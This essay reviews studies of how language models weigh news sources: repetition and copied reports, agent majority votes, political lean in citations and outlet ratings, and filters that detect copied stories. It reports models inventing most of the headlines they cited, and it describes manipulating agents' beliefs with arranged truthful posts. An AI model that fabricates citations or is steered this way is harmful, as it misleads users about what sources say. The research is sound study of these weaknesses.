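Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. If it gives A 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The average of this difference over all the pairs measures how much more weight the model gives one kind of source than another.

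Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution (government and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (named people and social media users). The models' combined ranking put government first and newspapers second. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers.

Repetition could overturn this ranking. The researchers set a government agency against social media users, the most and least trusted sources, and strengthened the users' side in three ways. In one version, two different users each had a copy of the same table. In another, a single table named both users. In the third, the same user's table appeared twice. The next table gives the average change in the models' preference, in percentage points, compared with one user and one table:

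| | One user named | Two users named |
|---|---|---|
| Users' table appears once | Starting point | 6.17 |
| Users' table appears twice | 30.04 | 33.90 |

Showing the table a second time therefore changed the preference by about 28 to 30 points, while adding a second person changed it by only about 4 to 6. All 13 models favoured the users over the government agency whenever the table appeared twice, but they still favoured the agency when the table appeared once with both names.

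It is hard to say how much a second anonymous user should count, since one may have copied the other, so the small effect of adding one could be reasonable. But there is no good reason for a model to change its answer because the same user's table appears twice.

Schuster and colleagues also instructed the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original ranking.

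The results of Schuster and colleagues conflict with those of Metales and colleagues, although both groups tested the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. When Schuster and colleagues made the model choose between two conflicting answers, it favoured a table that a single user had repeated. When Metales and colleagues asked whether one claim was true, the model rejected every claim that a single outlet had repeated. Repetition may be enough to decide between two closely matched answers, but not enough by itself to make the model accept a claim as true.

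Chatbots often face the first kind of task, because search results can contain conflicting reports. But Schuster and colleagues measured the models' preferences from the probabilities of the two options, without letting the models reason step by step first. A chatbot that writes out its reasoning might do better.

### How does a second message change a model's answer?

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) looked more closely at how much each additional message adds. Kawada and Kellis ran more than ten million trials on 12 open-weight models, including Google's Gemma 4. In the trials with repeated messages, nine of the models solved arithmetic problems while a calculator or a user suggested an answer. For example, a calculator might report that 4 × 28 + 15 is 137, when the answer is 127.

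They measured each message's effect on the logarithm of the odds, the scale on which independent pieces of evidence add. A second message that agreed with the first always added less than it would have alone. If each message alone would shift a model by 10 units, the fitted results imply that the two together would shift it by about 13 to 16, instead of 20.

Kawada and Kellis attribute this to a flaw in how the models weigh evidence, although it looks like sensible caution about sources that may not be independent, since the user might have read the answer off the calculator. In their explanation, the models gave too little weight to whatever they already favoured before a new message arrived. The first message's effect became part of what the model already favoured, and the second message partly displaced it. This also explains why later messages had more influence than earlier ones. The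 order in which a search engine lists two independent reports shouldn't affect how strongly they support a claim.

When the same calculator message appeared twice, however, the models largely discounted the second one. This contrasts with the strong repetition effect that Schuster and colleagues found. The difference may arise because a model can estimate an arithmetic answer without any messages but has no information about a fictional woman's nationality. It may also arise because the models in the newer study were mostly more recent. Neither study tests these explanations.

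Another finding by Kawada and Kellis matters for news, although they did not test news. The models were much more likely to accept a wrong answer if it was one they tended to produce themselves. The larger Gemma 4 model accepted its own most common wrong answers 65% of the time, compared with 6% for similar wrong answers. A model that learned a false report in training might likewise be unusually likely to accept a retrieved copy of that report. The model's memory and the search result would then agree because both came from the same article.

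### Do newer models notice shared evidence?

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including several released in 2026, on 500 scenarios. Each scenario involved a dispute, such as where an object was or which version of a document was current. They varied each source's record of accuracy, the quality of its evidence, and whether reports came from separate observations or from one observation passed on by messengers. They measured how far each change shifted the model's choices.

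The table shows the results for the five commercial and leading open models in their main set of 300 scenarios. The figures are changes in percentage points:

| Model | Effect of swapping the sources' records of accuracy | Effect of changing whether the evidence was independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 73.0 | 18.3 |
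| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0 | 0.7 |

All five could identify the source with the better record at least 98.8% of the time. But they used this information very differently. GPT-6 Sol always sided with the source that had the better record, and the independence of the evidence made almost no difference to its choices. GPT-5.4, an older model from the same company, did nearly the opposite.

This does not show that GPT-6 Sol was wrong, because the scenarios deliberately had no correct answer and a very reliable source might deserve more trust than two less reliable ones. A model's confidence can also change without changing which of two options it chooses. Still, developers can't assume that a newer model will give more weight to whether reports are independent.

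Shao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 2,976 problems. In every problem, two sources each gave three reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were, which source each came from and how strongly reports from the same source depended on one another. The researchers could therefore calculate the correct probability exactly and compare it with the model's answer.

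They also asked the models to repeat the task while counting only the first report from each source, which wastes evidence unless the reports are exact copies. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 problems, and their typical error grew to about 21 percentage points. The instruction itself causes almost exactly that much error, so their original answers must have been nearly perfect.

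Counting every report is correct when the reports are independent, so that result does not show that these two models discount copies. The evidence from Haiku 5.5 is clearer, since the instruction made its answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were exact copies. Counting each source once gives the exact answer for copies, so the size of the improvement means Haiku's original answers about copies were typically wrong by at least 17 percentage points. It was probably counting some copies as additional evidence, even though the prompt described how the reports were related.

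These tests were closer to probability exercises than to reading the news, since a newspaper article doesn't state that it has a correlation of 0.6 with another article. The models' success with independent reports suggests that arithmetic is not the main obstacle for the best of them. With real news, the harder task may be working out which articles depend on one another.

### Can a model recognise a problem and still ignore it?

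Several experiments suggest that a model's correct answer about whether two articles share a source is not enough to show that it can be trusted to weigh them.

Kawada and Kellis gave models logic puzzles whose solutions had to satisfy a list of conditions. When asked only to check proposed solutions, Qwen3-32B rejected every invalid one. When asked to solve the same puzzles with an invalid solution in the prompt, it adopted every solution it had rejected. All 12 models adopted at least 93% of the invalid solutions in this second task. Most could identify invalid solutions but did not use that ability when solving the puzzles.

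Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found something similar in a setting closer to conflicting news reports. They showed six models a workplace chat in which four sources estimated a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. In the most relevant version, an analyst disagreed with the other sources. The researchers measured the analyst's influence like this:

influence = (model's estimate − average of the others) / (analyst's figure − average of the others)

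A score of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and a score of 1 means it followed the analyst. For example, if the other sources say 82% and the analyst says 49%, a model that answers 55% has a score of (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or about 0.82.

When the analyst gave only a figure, the models mostly followed the other sources. When the analyst described a plausible method and gave supporting statistics, the average score was 0.72 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.68 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.58 for GPT-5.4 and 0.24 for a Qwen model. A detailed report could therefore outweigh agreement among the other sources, which is reasonable if the details are sound.

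Across the models and topics, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. In some trials, the analyst claimed to know the retention rate to within 0.03 percentage points after studying 2,400 customers, a precision that would require data on millions. All six models nearly always spotted the impossible retention figure when they reviewed it alone. But in the chat, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned it in only 12% to 29% of cases, and they often trusted the analyst anyway.

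Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the models to check the statistics. They conclude that this made the models more sceptical in general, since those that trusted impossible figures less also trusted valid ones less. Their numbers seem a little more encouraging for Claude Opus 4.5, which was much more selective than other models. Its score for impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.43, while its score for valid ones fell only from 0.68 to 0.63.

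Pradhan and Goley also varied how many of the other sources supported the analyst. The analyst's presentation seemed to matter less as support grew, but the influence score is a poor measure of this. When other sources agree with the analyst, their average moves closer to the analyst's figure, so it is harder to tell from the score whom the model is following. They therefore warn against comparing scores across different levels of agreement. Scores for different presentations can be compared when the same number of sources agree.

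A well-presented news report could hide weak evidence. For example, an article that reworks a press release might add precise figures and a description of methods. A model could then mistake it for original reporting and give it more weight than the plainer articles that dispute it.

### When several AI agents agree

Developers sometimes ask several copies of a model, or several different models, the same question and trust the answer if most of them agree. If the models all relied on the same articles, their answers are not independent confirmations, just as matching reports from several newspapers are not if every reporter phoned the same deputy mayor.

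Hu, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, using 1,090 rumours from six real news events. Five agents running the same model separately read a feed of social media posts. The posts were truthful, but the researchers arranged them to suggest a rumour that the posts did not establish. In the feed about the 2014 hostage crisis at a Sydney café, for example, a count of 13 people appeared beside reports about hostages, and agents concluded that there were 13 hostages.

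Individual agents accepted most of the rumours across the 14 models tested, averaging 74.4% for commercial models and 70.3% for open-weight ones. Taking a majority vote of the five agents barely helped, as acceptance was still between 59.6% and 75.0%, depending on the group of models. When the researchers gave another model the original posts and all five agents' reports, it still accepted between 57.7% and 69.5% of the rumours.

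These figures also suggest that the agents tended to accept the same rumours. If each agent had independently had a 72% chance of accepting each rumour, a majority would have accepted about 86% of the rumours. The actual majority rates were close to the individual agents' rates, as one would expect if a feed's content usually led all five agents to the same answer. In that case, the second, third and fourth agents to agree would add very little evidence.

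Hu and colleagues measured whether the agents accepted claims that the posts did not support. Some of the rumours may have been true, so the acceptance rates are not rates of false belief. The feeds were also designed to mislead, so ordinary news would probably cause fewer errors. But the result is a problem for anyone who uses a vote among agents to verify a claim, because the vote can't supply evidence that the posts lack.

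Using models from different companies does not solve this. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that models from three companies can agree strongly on a wrong answer when they read the same misleading documents.

### Would political opposition make copies more convincing?

None of these experiments gave the sources opposing political identities. Metales and colleagues mostly used outlets with invented names and no reputations. Schuster and colleagues used fictional newspapers partly to keep the politics of real ones from affecting the results. The experiments therefore can't show whether a model finds a story more convincing when one left-wing and one right-wing outlet report it than when two left-wing outlets do.

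To find out, researchers would need to vary the outlets' politics separately from whether their reports share a source. If two outlets reprint the same agency story, a model should be no more confident in it when the outlets are political opponents than when they are allies. A model that had merely learned to associate agreement between left and right with truth would be more confident when they are opponents.

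Llama 3.2's results give some reason to expect this mistake, since changing the outlets' names alone raised its acceptance of identical reports from 0% to 71%. Political labels would make the copies look even more different. But the names of Reuters, AP and BBC News did not make identical reports more convincing to any of the judges, so a model might become suspicious when political opponents publish the same words.

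## Do language models give left and right sources equal weight?

A model can detect agreement between political opponents only if it reads both sides and gives weight to both. A model that passes over right-leaning outlets will miss some of this agreement, and may treat a story reported by several left-leaning and centrist outlets as confirmed by all sides. Most models tested so far favour left-leaning and centrist outlets. It is less clear whether this is a political bias or a reasonable response to differences in how reliable the outlets are.

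### Choosing one article out of three

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models on news coverage of 3,855 events. For each event, they shuffled three articles that AllSides had classed as left, centre and right, and asked each model to act as a news editor and pick the one that best met journalistic standards.

The models picked right-leaning articles less often even when the researchers hid the outlets' names, and showing the names widened the gap. When the researchers swapped the names, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name, the models' choices largely followed the names. Most models would pick a right-leaning article if it seemed to come from a left-leaning or centrist outlet.

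In a second experiment, Khan and colleagues attached the names of 60 outlets to closely matched invented stories and counted how often the models chose each outlet. If names made no difference, the models would choose each outlet in about half its comparisons, and the standard deviation of these rates would be close to zero. It was 21 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18 for GPT-4.1 Mini.

Smaller models were the main exception. Qwen2.5-1.5B had a spread of only 8 points, and the smaller models in several families also chose fairly evenly among the left, centre and right articles. How developers train a model after its initial training seems to matter too. Llama 3.1 8B had a spread of 19 points, while a DeepSeek model of the same size, built from the same base model, had a spread of 4.

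Because the models had to pick a single article, even a slight preference could decide many of their choices. The experiments don't show that a model would ignore the other articles if it could use them all.

### Which outlets do models cite?

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, tested models on a task closer to a chatbot's normal work. They gave five models 1,340 questions about events in 2024, each with a short left-leaning article and a short right-leaning one, and counted how often the models cited each side in their answers. Human judges checked 50 of the questions and found the two articles equally relevant 94% of the time. If the models had no preference, each side would get half the citations.

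| Model | Share of citations to left articles | Identified an article's side from its text alone | Identified it from the outlet's name alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.5% | 54% | 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 59% | 96% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53.4% | 58% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 64% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.3% | 57% | 93% |

The preference was small but consistent. For example, 55.3% of Qwen2.5-14B's citations went to the left article. If the model cited that article once in every answer, it would have omitted the right article from about one answer in five.

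Most of the preference came from the outlets' names. It shrank to a slight lean when Dai and colleagues removed the names, and nearly reversed when they swapped them. The models seem to have relied on the names because they could barely identify an article's side from its text (last two columns of the table). But that test took its correct answers from AllSides' ratings of outlets, which often don't fit individual articles, so the low scores may understate how well the models could do this.

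Traditional search programs showed almost no preference when Dai and colleagues gave them the same pairs, favouring the left article between 49% and 51% of the time. The open web isn't balanced like these pairs. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search services and to Google and Bing. On all eight services, the sites with a political rating were left of centre on average. Some of the tilt in a chatbot's answer may therefore come from the pages available to it.

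The AI services also showed users fewer sources, an average of 4.3 pages per answer compared with 10.3 for the traditional engines. In 62% of its answers, Gemini cited only one site that Media Bias/Fact Check rates. A user who sees only one news source can't tell whether opposing sources agree.

When a model answers without searching, there may be no agreement between left and right sources. In *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025) gave small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic 12 statements about American politics and told them which were true. The models had to support or refute each statement with headlines from ten listed outlets, four on the left, three in the centre and three on the right. ChatGPT and Claude mostly cited The Washington Post, The New York Times and CNN, and rarely cited Fox News, the New York Post or the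 Washington Examiner. Gemini named none of the ten outlets in 99.4% of its final answers.

Most of the headlines also appear to be invented. A news search found nothing similar to 97% of ChatGPT's headlines or 99% of Claude's. If a model without search cites both CNN and Fox News for a claim, the user should first check that both articles exist.

### Does it help to ask for fairness?

In one version of their three-article test, Khan and colleagues told the models not to be swayed by "preconceived notions about certain news sources". The instruction did little to reduce the preference for left and centre outlets and sometimes increased it. Dai and colleagues tried two prompts, a general request for unbiased citations and a request to analyse each article's political bias before answering. In nearly all cases, both made the models favour left-leaning articles more.

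Neither study explains this result. The models may already treat left-leaning and centrist outlets as more neutral, and so cite them more often when asked for neutrality.

Carefully chosen prompts may work better. *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a program that searches for prompts that reduce the influence of outlets' names. The program worked for tasks such as predicting an article's political bias and summarising news, which differ from choosing what to cite.

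Deleting the names reduces the preference more directly, but Dai and colleagues warn that it also removes a useful clue to credibility. The agreement rule wouldn't work without the names, because a model needs to know who published each article to tell whether opponents agree.

### How do models rate outlets?

Models may favour some names because they rate those outlets as more reliable. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding AI Judgment*, showed three models the homepages of 2,302 outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable. The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85% to 97% of the outlets it considers unreliable. They made more mistakes about reliable outlets, and all three wrongly rated right-leaning ones as unreliable substantially more often than left-leaning or centrist ones.

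The models seemed to rely heavily on information from their training. When Loru and colleagues gave them only the web address, GPT-4o mini's score on a common 0-to-1 measure of accuracy fell only from 0.79 to 0.77. Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell from 0.85 to 0.78.

An unbiased judge could also make the uneven mistakes that look like political bias. In an invented example, an outlet needs 60 points out of 100 to count as reliable, and typical reliable outlets score 70 on the right and 90 on the left. If a judge's estimates had random errors with a standard deviation of 15 points, the judge would wrongly reject about 25% of the outlets scoring 70 but only 2% of those scoring 90. Loru and colleagues compared only the verdicts, so their results can't rule out this explanation.

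*Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2023, later revised to cover newer models) compared nine models' ratings of up to 7,523 news sites on a scale from 0 to 1. On average, a model's ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with human experts' ratings and 0.79 with another model's. The models therefore tended to depart from the experts in the same ways, so two models' agreement that an outlet is trustworthy is weaker evidence than it seems.

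The experts also rated left-leaning outlets higher on average. To account for this, Yang and Menczer subtracted the experts' rating from each model's rating. Seven of the nine models still favoured left-leaning outlets, meaning the gap between left and right was wider in their ratings than in the experts'. A model that spread its ratings over more of the scale would also produce a wider gap, even without a political preference.

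Another result suggests that some of the lean was a mistake. When Yang and Menczer told the models to identify as political independents, only four of the nine still leaned significantly left, and all nine agreed more closely with the experts than before.

Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, compared three models' ratings with those of different political groups as well as experts. The experts were Media Bias/Fact Check's reviewers. The table shows the correlations for the credibility of 27 American outlets:

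| Ratings by | Experts | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.81 | 0.36 | −0.05 | −0.24 |
| GPT-oss-120b | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Experts | | 0.72 | 0.77 | −0.47 |

The experts agreed much more with Democrats than with Republicans. Wenzel Neves and colleagues therefore suggest that models may look left-leaning because they agree with experts, not because they have a political preference of their own.

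The table only partly supports this. The experts agreed with Independents slightly more than with Democrats, so models that followed the experts should have agreed with Independents too. They hardly did. The wording of the questions may partly explain this, because the models rated outlets' factual reporting for the comparison with experts and outlets' trustworthiness for the comparison with the public.

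The models may also have learned the experts' ratings during training. GPT-oss-120b mentioned AllSides or Media Bias/Fact Check in 1.8% of its explanations. If the models memorised these ratings, their closeness to the experts doesn't show that they can judge an outlet for themselves.

### Does training for truthfulness make models lean left?

If left-leaning sources were more accurate, training a model to prefer true statements might also make it lean left. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested a related idea with *reward models*, which score a chatbot's answers during training so that it learns to produce higher-scoring ones. The researchers trained reward models on truthfulness data that excluded explicitly political content, then used them to score political statements. The left-leaning statements received higher average scores in 11 of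 12 cases.

This doesn't show that the left-leaning statements were truer. Many political statements express values, which a fact-checker can't mark as true or false. The truthfulness data might also have resembled left-leaning statements in style. The researchers found that ordinary reward models, without this special training, leaned left as well, and larger models leaned more, so the cause could lie partly in the data or methods developers commonly use.

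Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Through the LLM Looking Glass* (2025) had models choose between articles they had generated from different political perspectives. It lists three possible explanations for a preference: text from one perspective may merely look less biased, media associated with one party may publish more biased content, or the models themselves may be biased.

According to AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*, models can judge a text differently when told its author's nationality. This is easier to call a bias than some other reactions to a source, because nationality is poor evidence of whether an argument is sound.

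### What evidence would separate bias from reliability?

Models' responses change when outlets' names are swapped, but someone who can't check a story has good reason to consider who published it. In the browsing study described earlier, sites with almost entirely Republican audiences had lower NewsGuard scores than other sites. If a model's only information about a site is that it leans right, caution might be reasonable, but it would be wrong to apply the same caution to a right-leaning outlet with a good record.

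Researchers could test this by attaching the names of two outlets to the same story, a left-leaning one with a poor record and a right-leaning one with a good record. A model that follows reliability should favor the right-leaning outlet, while a model with a strong left-leaning bias should favor the left-leaning one. If both outlets had equally good records, a model that follows reliability should favor neither.

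An outlet's accuracy record should come from counting its errors, and the reviewers checking the claims shouldn't know which outlet published them. Otherwise the reviewers' own politics could affect the results. If they underrate right-leaning outlets, a model that copies their ratings will look accurate but still be biased.

Researchers have tried a simpler comparison on Wikipedia, which supplied nearly a third of the rated sites in Zhang and colleagues' search results. *Wikipedia’s news sources show a moderate liberal leaning* (Dolan, 2025) reports that this leaning appeared to persist after the researchers took the sources' reliability into account. This suggests that reliability doesn't fully explain Wikipedia's leaning, though its editors may choose sources for different reasons than a model does.

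For language models, the evidence so far suggests that both explanations are partly right. Experts do rate left-leaning outlets higher, but most of the models Yang and Menczer tested exaggerated the difference. None of these studies included the leading models of late 2026, whose preferences may differ.

### How does the preference affect the value of agreement?

In the earlier example of a right-wing candidate who hid a donation, a model that began at 10% should reach 69% after reading both outlets' reports, but only 18% after reading the left outlet's report alone.

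Now suppose that the candidate is left-wing, so that the left outlet's report is the one against interest. That report alone would bring the model's estimate to 53%, and adding the right outlet's report would again bring it to 69%. Neglecting right-leaning outlets therefore lowers the estimate by 51 percentage points when the claim hurts the right, but by only 16 when it hurts the left. A model that gives more weight to left-leaning sources could, oddly, give too little credence to true stories that damage the right.

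In the original example, a model might instead read the right outlet's report but give it a likelihood ratio of 3 rather than 10, so that the two reports together put the probability at 40%. If the outlet is careful with stories that hurt its own side, the lower ratio is prejudice, and the model should have reached 69%. If the outlet's record justifies a ratio of 3, then 40% is correct, and a model that treated the two sides equally for the sake of fairness would be overconfident at 69%.

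The preference can also lead a model to identify agreement between opponents where there is none. Two left outlets reporting the donation would justify a probability of only 31%. If the model classified one of them as neutral and the story as having support across the political spectrum, it might treat the pair as opposed and assign a probability of 69%.

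## How could a model use agreement more soundly?

Software can prevent some of these errors before a judge model reads anything. If three outlets have reprinted one agency story, a program can pass on a single copy so that the model doesn't count the story three times. Other methods retrain the model or use sources' mistakes to work out which of them copy. Researchers have tested all of these methods, mostly on invented or very simple claims. Each method either loses some true information or misses some kinds of shared sourcing.

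### One report per chain

Metales and colleagues tested the first repair in a simulated stream of news. Each run contained 500 true claims and 171 false ones, which arrived as short reports over 30 simulated days. Half of the true claims had one original source, and the rest had two or three. Each false claim started at one outlet, and ten others copied it word for word. The judge model saw either every report received so far or only the earliest report from each chain of copies. The table shows the share of claims that each judge accepted:

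| Judge model | False claims, all reports | False claims, one per chain | True claims, all reports | True claims, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Before rounding, the filter reduced accepted lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and accepted truths by at most 4.2 points. It helped least with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which tends to accept even a single report.

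Many lies still got through, partly because the simulated detector missed some copies. It recognised each copy 92% of the time, the rate the researchers had measured on lightly edited articles. With ten copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%. A missed copy then looks like a second source to the judge.

A further test used 15,084 real articles. The researchers inserted each claim after an article's first line and ran real detection programs on the text. Some of the lies now appeared in articles that phi4 had reworded, and in one version phi4 also invented names, figures and quotations to make the copies look like original reporting. Only phi4 and Llama 3.2 acted as judges. The table shows the share of false claims they accepted:

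| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per chain | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Reworded copies | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Reworded copies with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| Two coordinated sources, no copying | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |

The result for reprints is partly circular because the researchers chose chains that the same program had already found. The results for reworded copies don't have this problem. The judges read only the outlet's name and the inserted sentence, so the test measures how well the filter removes copies, not how well a model would assess whole articles.

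The filter lowered the share of true claims that phi4 accepted by 2.4 points and the share that Llama 3.2 accepted by 10 points. I think Llama's loss is less serious than it looks, since it had accepted some true claims only because outlets repeated them, which is a bad reason. In the test with reprints, the filter cut the share of phi4's accepted claims that were false from 27% to 6%.

### What copy detectors notice and miss

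The text detector links two articles if they share at least 60% of the five-word sequences found in either one. Rewording changes most of these sequences, so the detector linked none of the 10,260 reworded copies in the test on real articles.

A second detector compares the articles' details instead:

novelty = details in the later report that are missing from the earlier one / all details in the later report

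The details are names, figures, dates and quotations. A report counts as a copy if its novelty, the share of its details that are new, is below 0.4. If eight of the ten details in the station's story about the mayor's resignation were already in the newspaper's story, the station's story has a novelty of 0.2 and the program merges the two. If the station's reporter has interviewed a clerk and read the letter, so that six of the ten details are new, the novelty is 0.6 and the program keeps both.

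This detector caught 91% of the articles reworded by phi4, 81% of those reworded by Llama 3.2, and 90% of those reworded by Gemini 2.5 Flash. When phi4 added invented details, the detector caught 74%. It wrongly merged only one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had judged independent.

It did much worse with articles by human journalists. It detected only 11 of the 63 pairs that came from the same source (17%), because journalists who rework an agency story or press release usually add some names and figures. Raising the threshold to 0.5 would catch 30% of these pairs, but would also wrongly treat five of the 100 independent pairs as sharing a source. This is a serious weakness for checking the agreement rule, since reworked agency copy is a likely way for opposed outlets to share a source.

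The novelty test also doesn't account for how an article uses its details. "The minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" contain the same names, so a program could merge a story with an article that attacks it and discard the scrutiny that makes opposed outlets useful.

Metales and colleagues suggest adding the clues that journalists use, such as agency credits, common ownership, publication times and shared mistakes. Credits alone won't be enough, since the Dutch newspaper De Telegraaf never credited the agency whose text it used.

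### Why not just count chains?

A simpler rule would use no judge and accept any claim that appears in two chains. In the simulated stream, this rule accepted half of the true claims and 57% of the copied lies. The 57% is about the chance that the detector misses at least one of ten copies, because any missed copy looks like a second chain. A liar could therefore beat the rule by sending out more copies. A cruder rule that required three reports accepted every copied lie and only a quarter of the true claims.

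Better detection solved only part of the problem. On the real articles, the two-chain rule accepted 1% of reprinted lies, 10% of reworded ones and 45% of those with invented details. It still rejected half of the true claims, because only one source had reported them. When the researchers made 80% of the true claims in the simulated stream depend on one source, the rule accepted only 22% of all true claims.

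These rejected truths correspond to exclusives, stories that only one outlet has. Before the Iraq war, for example, reporters at Knight Ridder showed that many of the defectors' claims were suspect. A two-chain rule would have held back the reporters' findings until another outlet had done the same work, but it would have accepted the defectors' claims as soon as two outlets had interviewed them separately.

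Combining the rule with a good judge is also a poor tradeoff. A simulated judge that was right 90% of the time accepted 90% of the true claims and 12% of the copied lies. Also requiring two chains lowered acceptance to 44% of the true claims and 8% of the copied lies.

The agreement rule requires a second outlet from the other political side, where editors may have good reason to ignore the story. It will therefore reject even more true exclusives than a rule that accepts any second source.

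### Outlets that coordinate without copying

None of the copy filters stopped lies that two sources had agreed on and written up separately, because the filters detect copying and these reports weren't copied. Showing phi4 one report per chain only reduced its acceptance of these lies from 62% to 61%, and the two-chain rule accepted 99% of them.

Exposing a plan between outlets to publish the same lie requires evidence from outside their articles, such as a common funder or a shared motive. Copy filters don't help with this, but political opposition does, because opposed outlets seldom have a reason to plan a lie together. A third party can still coordinate their stories without their knowledge. The Iraqi National Congress did something like this when it supplied defectors to outlets with very different politics.

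### Can instructions or retraining help?

Telling a model to count each source once is easy, but it can make a good model worse. Shao and colleagues calculated that a model following this instruction perfectly would have a typical error of 21 percentage points when the reports are independent, 15 points when the correlation between them is 0.3, 11 points at 0.6 and zero for exact copies. Counting the majority verdict among each source's reports as one vote discards less evidence, with typical errors of about 14, 7, 3 and zero points in the same four cases.

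The instruction may still help a model that starts out badly. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 of 744 problems with independent reports, yet its answers became slightly more accurate. The instruction began to help Claude Haiku 5.5 somewhere between correlations of 0.3 and 0.6. A developer would have to test the instruction on the specific model, using reports about as dependent on each other as those the model will encounter.

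Schuster and colleagues retrained a model to be less affected by repetition. They used two versions of Google's small Gemma 3 4B. The "teacher" stayed fixed and was given two conflicting tables once each. The "student" was given the same tables with one repeated, and was trained to bring its answer closer to the teacher's. The training also gave some weight to matching the teacher when neither table was repeated, to preserve the student's original preferences among sources.

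The researchers trained the student on examples from newspapers and named individuals, then tested it on government agencies and social media users, which were not in the training examples. Before retraining, repeating a table with no named source shifted the model's preference away from a government agency by 45.9 percentage points. After retraining, the shift was 9.6 points, a reduction of 79.2%.

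The model lost some of its ability to distinguish sources. Its preference for a government agency over an unnamed source fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, or 72.5% of the original. But its preference for an agency over a social media user rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

These results come from one small model and depended on a prompt telling it to consider the sources' credibility. The training covered only exact repetition, so it may not help with a reworded agency story. Schuster and colleagues point out that simply deleting duplicates would have worked in their experiment, though it would be harder with real search results.

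### Finding copiers by their mistakes

Database researchers look for shared errors, which can reveal copying even when the wording differs. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) compare this to a teacher marking a multiple-choice quiz. Two pupils who give the same wrong answers have probably copied, whereas shared right answers may just mean that both studied.

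Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, turned this idea into a formula. For example, suppose two websites each get a detail right 80% of the time, and there are 50 equally likely ways to get it wrong. If the sites work separately, they give the same wrong answer with probability 0.2 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0008. If one site copies 80% of its details from the other, that probability rises to 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.0008, or about 0.16. The likelihood ratio for copying is therefore about 200:

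| The two sites' answers | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies | Likelihood ratio for copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same right answer | 0.64 | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Same wrong answer | 0.0008 | 0.16 | 200 |
| Different answers | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.2 |

One shared mistake would raise a 10% suspicion of copying to 96%, while one shared correct answer would raise it only to 12%.

*Scaling up Copy Detection* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with ten invented sources that list the capitals of American states. Two of the sources agree on Trenton, Phoenix, Albany and Austin, all correct, and the formula gives only a 21% probability that one copied the other. Another two also share four answers, but three are wrong ("Atlantic" for New Jersey, New York City for New York and Miami for Florida), and the probability of copying is over 99.99%.

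In practice, nobody tells the program which answers are wrong, so it starts with a guess. It then identifies likely copiers, gives their answers less weight, chooses the best-supported answers, and repeats these steps until the results settle. The results can still be wrong, and discounting copies can't help if no source has reported the right answer. In the same example, the program assigns a 92% probability to Orlando being Florida's capital. None of the ten sources listed the correct answer, Tallahassee, and Li and colleagues seem to have missed the mistake.

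Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for computer science books. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. The most common author list was correct for 71% of them. Adjusting for copying between stores raised this to 83%, and also considering each store's accuracy and the similarity between lists raised it to 89%. The most-copied stores were not especially reliable, since a vote among the top ten alone was right only 58% of the time.

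*Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared several such programs on websites that list share prices and flight times. The programs found the correct value for 96% of items on average, but inaccurate information about who copied whom could make the results worse.

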